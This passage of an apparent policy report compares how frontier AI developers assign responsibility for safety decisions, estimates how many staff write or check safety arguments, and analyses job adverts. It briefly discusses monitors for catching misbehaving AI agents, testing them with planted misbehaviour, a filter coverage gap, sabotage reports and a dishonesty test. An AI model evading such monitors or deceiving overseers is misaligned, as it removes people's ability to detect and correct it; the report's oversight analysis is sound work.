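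The argument resembles a safety case because it has a claim, evidence and a standard set in advance. The standard is a category rather than a probability, which leaves much to the judgement of the two officers. Meta had made the same kind of argument in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, and again in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a version that uses several AI agents on one problem. The second report concluded that the extra reasoning had not moved the model into a higher risk category.

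Meta's rules for these reports require writers to disclose known problems that could make the tests a poor guide to real risks, such as training that makes a model's reasoning harder to follow. Writers must also describe the time and resources spent on evaluation. These rules make it easier for outsiders to find faults, but Meta does not assign anyone inside the company to look for them. Its red teamers belong to the team that writes the argument and, judging by the team's name, they attack the model.

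Meta does have a more general check. Its "Lines of Defense" model divides responsibility for risk much as the Three Lines Model does, and an internal governance function periodically reviews risk management and checks that product teams comply. Meta doesn't say whether this function reports to management or to the board, so outsiders can't tell whether it belongs to the second line or the third. The institute's evidence sheet lists no internal or external audit function at Meta.

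Meta is still developing a procedure for employees to report suspected breaches of its framework anonymously. All reports will eventually reach the governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director, including complaints about the director. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, lets employees take concerns to at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The experts also criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company, which could discourage current staff from speaking up.

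Meta also requires a risk review for every launch across the company. NPR reported in 2025 that Meta planned to automate much of its product risk review, including privacy and the safety of young users. It is unclear whether frontier models go through the automated part. If they do, Meta would be relying on AI for one of the few checks that the director does not run.

The second version of Meta's framework is stricter than the first in some ways and looser in others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the first version, in which Meta looked for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. The second version covers models that would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, which should include more models, and adds loss of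 control as a risk. But for models that reach the critical threshold, Meta now promises only the measures listed elsewhere in the framework, and the experts judged that it had weakened its commitment to pause.

In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. It is unclear whether the objection came from the preparedness team, the security staff or Zuckerberg himself. In its survey answers, Meta had described its framework as "substantially implemented". The survey asked companies that chose this answer to list what was still missing, and Meta listed nothing.

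### xAI

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has published several safety frameworks without naming the person who decides whether a model is safe enough. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, according to Expansión's *Elon Musk al estrado* (2026), a Mexican news report.

In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework that applied only to models it had not yet begun to develop, and promised an update within three months. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July without publishing any safety tests. The final version of the framework, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), came out on 20 August. The next framework was dated 31 December, the day before California's law took effect, and another followed on 30 June 2026.

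Under the August 2025 version, xAI would accept a model's loss-of-control risk if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. According to the institute's evidence sheet, xAI also left open who made deployment decisions and argued that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks found in testing.

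The June 2026 version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), uses much of the vocabulary of the EU code of practice. xAI promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and will proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. However, the framework sets no numerical limits and still does not identify who judges what is acceptable. It makes "risk owners" responsible for reducing risks and watching for incidents but does not give their names or posts.

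In its two-sentence governance section, xAI promises "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to make sure its risk staff follow the framework. Lawyers could find a missed assessment this way, but they would probably not notice that a test measured the danger poorly. In August 2025 xAI also said it intended to publish test results and information about how well it followed its framework. The 2026 version of the framework commits it only to documenting its assessment results.

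Some of the people responsible for safety left xAI while the documents were changing. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Two co-founders, including Ba, and at least six other researchers left within a few weeks. Norman Mu left in the same week as Ba and wrote on X that he had led the safety team through its first official framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training. If so, the same team wrote the rules, helped build the safeguards and documented the results. It is unclear who does this work now.

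Press reports based on unnamed sources have described xAI's safety team as very small. One former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", and The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* repeated the remark. It conflicts with Mu's account if taken literally, so it is better read as an angry judgement about the company's priorities than as a description of its staff. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said some people had left in a reorganisation meant to make the company faster.

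Devin Kim, a former engineer, has made a more specific accusation under his own name. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim, made in a California lawsuit, that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders. If his allegations are true, xAI dismissed someone who was doing part of a checker's job.

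The institute's experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. For the first time since the Index began, xAI did not answer the survey. The experts assessed its August 2025 framework, although xAI had published a newer one in December. The June 2026 version came too late for them to consider. It might earn a better grade for identifying risks, but their complaint about the lack of a decision-maker would still apply.

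### Microsoft and Amazon

The Index does not cover Microsoft or Amazon, but METR counted both among the twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, Microsoft tracks dangerous capabilities in weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and rates each as low, medium, high or critical. In the first version, from February 2025, staff sent their assessments and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, who decided whether to deploy the model. Microsoft also placed the process under its existing internal audit function and board oversight.

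Of the companies in this section, Microsoft described the arrangement closest to a third line, or internal audit. It is unclear whether its auditors have ever examined a frontier model decision, and a company with a large audit department could promise such audits without hiring anyone. Microsoft does not name a team that writes the recommendation, which is a short safety argument.

Amazon gives the people who build its models a larger role. In a passage METR quotes, the development team applies the safeguards when a model crosses a critical threshold. Under Amazon's 2025 framework, the evaluators report a crossing to senior leaders, including the executive in charge of model development, and the leaders review the safeguards before release. That year Amazon also published an evaluation concluding that its Nova Premier model was safe to release, but it has not described a separate team that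 tried to refute this safety argument.

### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral, the leading French developer, came last in the Index. It signed the Seoul commitments but had no published framework when the institute collected its evidence. The experts noted that its leaders play down frontier risk. Mistral may have internal documents or have sent some to the EU's AI Office in confidence, so the lack of a public framework does not prove that nobody there does the work.

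DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have not published frameworks either. They have signed a Chinese industry pledge that is more specific about staff than the Seoul one. Signatories promise to appoint a leader responsible for AI security and safety and to set up specialised teams to assess risks. The institute's evidence sheet lists no such leader at any of the three and no binding national rules in China on this kind of risk governance, though a voluntary standard covers leadership, resources and defined responsibilities.

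Z.ai, the only Chinese company to answer the survey, said its Safety Center had more than ten technical staff. They work on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to get round the model's safeguards, so they build safeguards rather than write or check safety arguments. Z.ai also said it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, and an internal plan for keeping advanced AI under control. It had not published the plan because the field was changing quickly.

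At Alibaba, the team that makes the Qwen models and the company's central security team both work on safety. The security team could check the Qwen team's work, but Alibaba has not said that the security team reviews safety arguments. DeepSeek did not answer the Index's survey, and the experts found little to assess. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is not in the Index or on METR's list of companies with published policies. There is no public sign that Moonshot has a named owner of frontier risk or a team that writes safety arguments.

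### The four answers compared

In the table, "nothing published" means that the company may have the function but has not described it publicly. "Does not exist" does not appear in the table because it would need confirmation from the company or good evidence from inside it, and no answer has either.

| Company | Named owner of frontier risk | Team that writes a safety argument | Separate team that checks it | Published product |
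|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Chief AI Officer, supported by a Director of Alignment and Risk | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment team, with the AI Security Team | Governance function reviews the process; nothing published on a team that tests the argument | Framework and reports on Muse models |
| xAI | "Risk owners", without names or posts | Safety team in 2025, according to its former leader; nothing published on its successor | Legal and compliance reviews; nothing published on technical reviewers | Frameworks and model cards |
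| Microsoft | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, in the 2025 framework | Nothing published | Internal audit, in general terms | Framework |
| Amazon | Senior leaders, including the head of model development | Evaluators report results; nothing published on a dedicated team | Nothing published | Framework and Nova Premier evaluation |
| Mistral | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published |
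| DeepSeek | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published |
| Alibaba | Nothing published | Two teams work on safety; nothing published on arguments | Nothing published | Nothing published |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Nothing published | Safety Center builds safeguards; nothing published on arguments | Nothing published | Nothing published |
| Moonshot | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published |

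## How many people do this work?

No frontier developer appears to have published the number of people who write or check its safety arguments. Outsiders have instead counted "safety staff", a much larger group that includes researchers, evaluators and the people who build safeguards. The best-known count found 373 of them at four companies in early 2026, most of whom probably do no assurance work.

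### The Glass.ai count

On 18 March, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) that 373 people had been identified as working full time on making AI systems safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The count came from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm she turned to after the leading AI companies declined to give her staff figures. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees between them, so safety staff made up at most 3.4% of the total. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373, and the other three companies employed the remaining 254, which Olson did not break down by company.

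Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for signs of safety-related work. According to Olson's column, as reprinted in the Indian newspaper Mint, that work included keeping AI tools in line with human values, making them secure and preventing them from driving users into psychosis. The firm also included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay people for reporting flaws. Bug hunters are often not employees, so "working full time" cannot describe everyone on the list.

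Glass.ai will also have missed people, as Olson acknowledged. An engineer who builds filters against biological weapons may call herself a software engineer on LinkedIn, or have no profile.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none supplied its own figure. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams' work and that considerably more than 119 of its employees worked mainly on making advanced AI less dangerous. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not reply.

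The objection is plausible, especially from Google DeepMind, whose safety leaders have described frontier safety work as spread across many Google teams. But the companies have the payroll records that would settle it. Even if Anthropic is right, many of the uncounted people probably build safeguards rather than write or check the arguments about them.

Olson thought the investment in safety looked like a "rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful models. Headcount is weak evidence for that, because a small team can do important work. She mentioned that a core team of roughly a dozen people, in a company of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work for which DeepMind's chief executive shared a Nobel Prize, and that one person was the main author of the long constitution Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour. Olson gave these examples to show that companies get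 a lot of credit for small investments. Headcount is more useful for judging whether a company has enough reviewers for the number of models it releases.

The Anthropic figure also became outdated quickly. The company had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If the workforce grew at a steady percentage rate, it numbered about 3,100 in mid-March, and the 119 were just under 4% of it. In August, Anthropic moved roughly 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Glass.ai counted security as safety work, so a repeat of its search might find twice as many people at Anthropic even if the company had hired nobody new to write or review safety arguments.

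### A count of the whole field

Six months before Olson's column, McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that AI safety employed about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Two half-time people count as one FTE. The estimate covers the whole field, including universities, charities and government bodies. His estimates for 2022 had been 300 and 100.

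McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites. For each one he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he called an intuitive guess at its headcount. He estimated 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, a total of 85, or about 14% of the technical field. He also estimated 10 non-technical FTEs each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but did not list Anthropic in that category.

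Some readers were surprised that the company figures were so low. McAleese replied that he had counted only teams working full time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, and had relied on the companies' research agendas and publications. He accepted that he might be underestimating, because the companies had grown fast and many of their staff might sometimes work on safety. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. A member of that team had said in 2024 that any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible, so McAleese's 30 was at the bottom of a range that was already a year old.

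One reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years rose each time he revised them, possibly because he kept discovering organisations that had existed for years. The reader suggested that the 2025 figure might therefore be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese attributed part of the change to a new modelling assumption. Some errors also made his count too high. He had listed one organisation twice, and a researcher at a university centre that he put at 25 FTEs said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

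The new assumption also means the data can't show how company teams grew. McAleese gave each organisation its 2025 size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010. The 21% annual growth he found in technical staff therefore comes only from new organisations joining the list. It leaves out hiring at existing ones, such as Google DeepMind, whose main safety team reported growing by 37% in the first part of 2024.

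The estimates for the three leading developers differ mainly because the people who made them were counting different groups. The table includes an estimate of the number of AGI safety staff at OpenAI that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, gave to Fortune.

| Estimate | Date | Figure | Who is included | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, for OpenAI | August 2024 | About 16, down from about 30 | People working on AGI safety | A former employee's knowledge |
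| Google DeepMind's main safety team | August 2024 | 30 to 50 | Members of one team and, at the upper end, people close to it | A team member's statement |
| McAleese | September 2025 | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 | Full-time technical safety research teams, in FTEs | Public information and judgement |
| Glass.ai | March 2026 | 373 at four companies, 119 of them at Anthropic | Anyone whose public record suggested safety work | Automated search |

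None of these estimates is for assurance staff. The estimate for Anthropic was 40 people under one definition and 119 under another six months later, and hiring probably explains only part of the difference.

### Correcting a count for its errors

A count can include people who don't belong and leave out people who do. If the size of both errors is known, a short calculation corrects for them. Let *C* be the number of people counted, *p* the share of them who truly belong, and *r* the share of all the true staff whom the search found. The count then contains *C* × *p* true staff. These are a fraction *r* of everyone who should have been on the list, so:

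true number = *C* × *p* / *r*

Two pairs of rates give very different results for the 373:

| Share who belong (*p*) | Share found (*r*) | Calculation | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 373 × 0.8 / 0.4 | 746 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 373 × 0.6 / 0.9 | About 249 |

These rates are illustrative, since nobody has published measured rates for Glass.ai's search. In the upper row, most people on the list belong there, but the search missed more than half of the real staff, which is roughly what the companies imply. In the lower row, the search found nearly everyone, but four in ten names were bug hunters, temporary fellows or engineers with vague titles. Neither case is absurd, and the upper row's estimate is three times the lower row's.

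Under this formula, the true number is higher than the count only when *p* is greater than *r*. A company that calls the count too low is therefore claiming that the share of real staff Glass.ai missed is larger than the share of its list that it included by mistake. Vague job titles could cause either error, so the claim needs evidence.

Anyone who has the list can measure *p* fairly easily by drawing 50 names at random and investigating each person's job. If 40 of the 50 do this work, *p* is about 0.8, give or take ten percentage points. Measuring *r* takes a separate set of people known to do the work. For example, six people wrote or internally reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025, and a researcher could check how many of them the search found. But six is too few for a reliable rate, and people who sign a public report are easier to find than their colleagues. Outsiders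 cannot make either check on the Glass.ai count because Olson published totals without names.

Both rates also depend on who is being counted. If "safety staff" means everyone whose job reduces risk, *p* for the Glass.ai list may be high and *r* low. If the count covers only people who write or check safety arguments, *p* falls sharply, because most people on the list do other work.

### Combining two lists

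Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, also works with two lists of names. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch is roughly the share of the lake's fish they caught the first time.

Suppose a researcher finds 60 safety staff at a company through LinkedIn and 40 through the author lists of its safety reports, and 20 people appear on both. The researcher has then found half of the report authors on LinkedIn. If the same share of all the company's safety staff can be found there, the company has 120 of them. The researcher has found 80 different people, so about 40 are on neither list. In general, the estimated total is the number of people on one list times the number on the other, divided by the number on both.

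The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 96 with 25 shared names and 160 with 15. For a small team, where the overlap might be three or four people, the estimate would not be very reliable.

The method also assumes that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other. Staff at AI companies probably break this assumption, because the people who sign reports are also the people with detailed LinkedIn profiles. For example, a company might have 200 safety staff, half of whom publish and speak in public and each have a 50% chance of appearing on any given list. The other half work quietly and each have a 10% chance. Each list would then have about 60 names, with about 26 on both, and the formula would give 138, which is nearly a third too low.

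Other problems push the estimate in different directions:

| Problem | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Prominent staff tend to be on both lists | Too low |
| Some staff never appear in any public source | Too low |
| The lists cover different jobs, such as engineers on LinkedIn and writers in report credits | Too high |
| One list includes people who do not do safety work | Too high |
| The researcher fails to match two versions of one person's name | Too high |
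| People join and leave between the dates of the two lists | Too high |

Turnover and growth are a serious problem at companies like Anthropic, whose workforce multiplied by 5.6 in 21 months. A LinkedIn search from 2026 and a set of report credits from 2024 would describe very different companies, so both lists should come from the same few months. Cleaning the lists by hand removes wrong names and bad matches. A third list, such as speakers at safety conferences, would help a researcher check whether some people tend to appear on every list and adjust for it. Staff who leave no public trace would still be missing from all of the lists.

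There seems to be no published estimate of how many people do this work at any frontier developer. The most likely error would come from relying on prominent staff, which would make the count too low. A carefully matched estimate would therefore be more useful as a probable minimum than as a best guess.

### From safety staff to assurance staff

Signed documents are a better guide to assurance work than job titles, because they can link a person to a task. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report names six writers and reviewers, equal to 5% of the 119 people Glass.ai found at the company a few months later. The number doing assurance work is certainly higher, because two of the three founding members of the Alignment Stress-Testing team were not among the six, and Anthropic's regular risk reports now cover more subjects than sabotage.

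A researcher could list the people named in a year's risk reports, system cards and safety frameworks, remove those who only built a safeguard or ran a test, and count the remaining writers and reviewers separately. The separate counts matter because a company with ten writers and no reviewers is in a very different position from one with five of each.

Counting credited names works best at Anthropic. Meta credits teams but not individuals, Google DeepMind no longer lists the contributors to its framework, and David Robinson's part in OpenAI's launch reports became widely known only when he resigned. A comparison of name counts across companies would therefore partly measure how often each company credits individuals.

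Lawyers and compliance staff are also unlikely to be credited in technical reports, so using document credits to compare assurance hiring with compliance hiring would undercount compliance staff.

Some credited people spend only part of their time on the work, and many contributors get no credit. The pilot report took about six months. If its four writers each spent half their time on it, their work would add up to one person working full-time for a year. They also consulted hundreds of colleagues, some for perhaps an hour. Three hundred hour-long consultations would add about two months of one person's work. A company could accurately describe such a project as involving hundreds of staff, and an outsider could just as accurately describe it as one or two people's work.

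With guessed rates, the correction formula can turn the safety count into an assurance count. If one in ten of the 119 wrote or checked safety arguments, and Glass.ai found half of the people who did, Anthropic had about 24 assurance staff. If the share was one in twenty and Glass.ai found 80%, it had about seven. These estimates and the few names in the credits suggest that Anthropic had between a handful and a few dozen such people in early 2026, and probably not hundreds. This range is a judgement, and there is too little evidence to make a similar one for other developers.

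Almost no one doing this work at Anthropic would meet the company's rule for outside reviewers, which bars them from having a financial interest in the company. After Anthropic's shares went on sale in November 2026, about 5,100 of its employees, or 96%, held stock worth more than $1 million, according to data from the shareholding tracker Hill.com in Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese news report.

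### What company filings add

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing describes the business to investors, as required before a company sells shares to the public. On its cover, Anthropic said that its legal form was consistent with its commitment to AI safety.

The figure of 5,300 employees comes from the filing, but it is unclear whether the filing breaks them down by function. Press reports of the filing give only the companywide total. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) describes nearly 440 pages, 93 of which list risk factors, beginning with models that behave in unintended or misaligned ways, but it gives no count of the people who assess those risks.

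The spending figures are no more specific. Press reports give totals for personnel, for computing and infrastructure, and for sales, marketing and partnerships, but none for safety. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) also found $8.76 billion of "other expenses" in the first half of 2026 that the summary pages did not explain. Outsiders cannot assume that any particular share of that sum went to safety.

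A second company document, a report on how employment at Anthropic is changing, comes closer to a breakdown. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, based it on internal employment records, surveys and interviews. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce over a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. If the lower share still applied at the end of September, Anthropic had just under 3,000 technical staff. Most of them presumably build models and products, so this is only an upper limit on the number of technical staff doing assurance work.

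The Institute's report shows that Anthropic can sort its employees by department, seniority and type of work. Anthropic could therefore have given Olson a number, even if it had to explain that some people belong in more than one category.

Public filings from other developers are likely to help less. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and has about 22,000 employees, according to Tiền Phong. Most of them presumably work on rockets and satellites, so the companywide total is even less useful for estimating xAI's safety staff than Anthropic's total is for estimating its own. Alphabet's total has the same problem for Google DeepMind. Job postings give some idea of the jobs a company wants to fill, but not of how many people already do them.

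### Measures other than heads

Companies also devote computing power to safety, and sometimes promise it. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, which was a fixed amount. If the company's total had later grown tenfold, that amount would have been 2% of it. Such a percentage is informative only if the company says which total it refers to.

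Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026), and one per cent of that is about $90 million. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) put the company's average personnel cost at about $322,000 per worker for one quarter, roughly two-thirds of it in stock. At that rate, $90 million would pay for about 140 people for six months, which is more than the number of safety staff Glass.ai found at the company. Moving one percentage point of computing spending to safety work could therefore matter as much as doubling the safety staff, but a headcount would not reflect the change.

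But the computing bill includes the cost of answering customers' questions, which the press reports do not separate from research. Safety computing is also as hard to define as safety staff. Filtering every customer conversation protects people and uses a lot of computing power, but it is first-line work. Reviewing a safety argument uses very little, so a company could put a large share of its computing power into safety and still have nobody checking whether its safeguards work as described.

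Monitoring cost is more closely linked to assurance, because many safety arguments now depend on the claim that the company would notice a misbehaving model. The cost depends on how much activity is monitored and how expensive the monitor is to run. Suppose a monitoring model costs a twentieth as much as the AI agent it monitors. Monitoring everything would add 5% to the cost of the agents, and monitoring a random fifth of their work would add 1%. Neither figure means much without a test of how often the monitor catches planted misbehaviour, since a low cost may reflect efficiency or neglect. Coverage also needs checking, because average spending would not reveal a gap like the one at Anthropic, whose filters against biological weapons missed contractors' conversations for eleven months.

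People cannot do most of this monitoring themselves. Financial Express reports that in August 2026 the AI agents that Anthropic's employees directed worked about six times as many hours as the employees did. Anthropic had 5,300 employees, so the agents worked as many hours as about 32,000 people would. If reviewers could read the agents' records fifty times faster than the agents produced them, Anthropic would need about 640 reviewers, well above the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found across all four companies. The fifty is an invented figure, but even at a more optimistic speed a company would still need automated monitors, with people looking at whatever the monitors flag.

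AI systems also do part of the assurance work. Claude reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August, for example. In Anthropic's research organisations, agents worked 19 hours for every human hour in August, and Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Mint. Evaluations consist largely of code, so a small team can probably build and run many more tests than one of the same size could in 2024. Headcounts leave out the work AI systems do, so comparing staff numbers in 2024 and 2026 would understate the growth in what assurance teams can produce.

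Agent hours can't be converted directly into reviewers, though, because ten reviews by copies of the same model are likely to share the same blind spots, so they are worth much less than ten independent opinions. There is also some evidence that the models' judgement is not keeping up with their other skills. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark measures judgement about which AI safety research is worthwhile. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that, once a shortcut is removed from the test, scores have been declining over time, with some falling below chance, especially for OpenAI's models. He suggests that the models may have a different research philosophy from the people who set the answers. If so, the low scores reflect disagreement rather than incompetence, but a company would still need people to decide which side was right.

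The most useful figures for a company to publish may therefore be the hours people spent writing the safety argument for a release and the hours other people spent trying to find fault with it. Meta's rules for its model reports and the EU code already require some reporting of the resources spent on evaluation, but neither clearly covers the hours spent checking the argument.

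## What kinds of staff are developers advertising for?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all advertised in 2026 for people to write or check safety arguments. At Anthropic, the only company with a detailed listing, vacancies for people who enforce the rules on users were far more visible than these roles. Job adverts are useful evidence because, unlike headcounts, they describe duties.

### What a vacancy can show

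A company's job adverts show what mix of work it intends to add. They do not show its current staff, as Denain and Hutcheson (2026) warn in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. A team with 20 open posts could be large and growing, or might not exist yet, and one advert might lead to one hire, ten hires or none.

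Safety adverts have the same problems. Google DeepMind sought two people through a single advert, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*. OpenAI advertised for a researcher on biological and chemical risks in March 2026 and for a similar job in July. OpenAI may have failed to fill the first post, or filled it and wanted another person, so adding up monthly counts could count one job twice.

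Adverts also leave out people who change jobs inside a company, such as the engineers Anthropic reassigned in August. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article, adds that adverts do not cover posts a company fills through private contacts. Companies may well fill some reviewer posts that way, since suitable people are scarce.

### The published counts

That article used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to sort 708 open posts at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, apparently at the end of 2025. Anthropic had the most safety vacancies. OpenAI's were for conventional security work rather than AI safety, and the article reports little of note at Google DeepMind.

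The categories do not separate out assurance work. "Safety/Security" combined AI safety with security engineering, alignment research counted as research, and lawyers were grouped with human resources and finance. An advert for someone to check safety arguments could have been placed in any of these categories. The sorting also looks unreliable in places. The article describes Google DeepMind as the only one of the three developers with hardware vacancies, yet mentions camera engineers at OpenAI.

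Denain and Hutcheson collected their data in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related work had grown from 17% to 31% of open posts at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, making it the largest category at both. Research made up 12% of posts at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. They gave no share for safety posts, but they found three Anthropic vacancies for lawyers to negotiate data centre contracts, so a rise in legal hiring may be unrelated to safety law.

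The two analyses can't be combined to show a trend. The newsletter article put sales at about 40% of vacancies at both companies, well above the later figures, probably because it used a broader definition of sales. Denain and Hutcheson also reported that 21 chip-related posts were 3% of OpenAI's vacancies, which implies about 700 vacancies at OpenAI alone, nearly as many as the article found at all three companies.

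In November 2026 the job board run by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, listed 39 posts at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI in AI safety, policy and security. 80,000 Hours lists only the Anthropic posts it feels confident recommending, so the tally depends partly on its staff's judgement. The tally also combines safety, policy and security posts.

On 15 July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* found 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent dangerous misuse of its models. The job site refresh.cv had counted 379 open posts at the company in June, so these were very roughly one in twelve of its vacancies.

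| Count | Date | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Three AI Labs* | About the end of 2025 | All open posts at three companies | 708 |
| Denain and Hutcheson | Early March 2026 | Share of open posts in sales and in research | Anthropic 31% and 12%; OpenAI 28% and 7% |
| Axios | 15 July 2026 | Anthropic posts to prevent dangerous misuse | 32 |
| 80,000 Hours | November 2026 | Recommended safety, policy and security posts | Anthropic 39; Google DeepMind 28; OpenAI 28 |

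### The weapons and misuse specialists

Axios described Anthropic's 32 vacancies as jobs to stop people using AI to make anything from explosives to nuclear weapons, though it also mentioned financial scams and cybercrime. Jobs dealing with other kinds of misuse may outnumber those dealing with weapons. Inference Jobs' *Safeguards (Trust & Safety) Jobs*, a listing from about the same day, includes 14 Anthropic posts. Nine are for "enforcement analysts", three of whom would deal with weapons. The other six would cover subjects such as child safety, stolen accounts and users who return after a ban.

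Axios also made its count during a burst of recruitment, and a count two weeks earlier would have been lower. On 10 July, Anthropic published *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026), *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) and a third analyst post, for integrity and authenticity. It added a fourth, for access controls and identity, on 13 July.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the job titles name the exact harm to attract the right candidates, and that the company hires such experts to stress-test its systems before release. But the analysts' main duties begin after release. According to *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms*, the analyst will "read real model interactions" and quickly decide whether a user is doing harmless research or planning an attack. This work involves assessing users rather than the company's safety argument.

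OpenAI and Anthropic also advertised different jobs for weapons experts. Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic was advertising for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, with at least five years' experience in defence against them, to help decide how its models handle dangerous information. OpenAI wanted a biological and chemical researcher to design tests and write evaluation cards and capability reports that leaders could rely on at launch. The OpenAI post is much closer to assurance, although the press covered the two adverts together.

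### Five classes of work

The coding scheme below sorts adverts by their main duty, whatever the job title.

| Class | Question that decides it |
|---|---|
| Writes or checks safety arguments | Will this person help decide what the evidence shows about risk, or explain it in a safety document? |
| Runs evaluations | Will this person test what a model can do or tends to do? |
| Builds safeguards | Will this person make models or systems safer directly? |
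| Enforces usage policy | Will this person set or apply the rules on what users may do? |
| Legal, regulatory or audit | Will this person advise on the law, or show that the company meets an external standard? |

The sample contains 28 adverts: 14 from Anthropic, 10 from OpenAI and four from Google DeepMind. Many copies are undated, and the rest date from March to August 2026. All involve safety, regulation or security compliance. The sample is not random, so its proportions may not reflect the companies' hiring as a whole.

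Seven adverts are for staff who **write or check safety arguments**. The clearest example is Anthropic's advert for a *Research Operations, External Artifacts* specialist, who will run the production of risk reports, collect material from dozens of researchers, look for claims that contradict one another, and edit the text, "pushing back when a safety argument doesn't hold together". Anthropic also wanted someone to do the same for system cards, "pushing back when an explanation doesn't hold together". Both would work alongside the writers, so neither would be an independent critic, as members of the Alignment Stress-Testing team are.

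OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Governance* will prepare assessments for senior leaders and governance bodies, and must "test assumptions, identify gaps or conflicting evidence". The work may include support for the company's safety advisory process or for board oversight. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind* has more responsibility, and will lead a team, judge whether safeguards are "adequate for further development and deployment", and write the external safety reports. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed the post in late August. The listing suggests that Google DeepMind's frontier safety staff draft its safety arguments. The same person would also be in charge of updating the Frontier Safety Framework, helping to set its thresholds and judging models against them.

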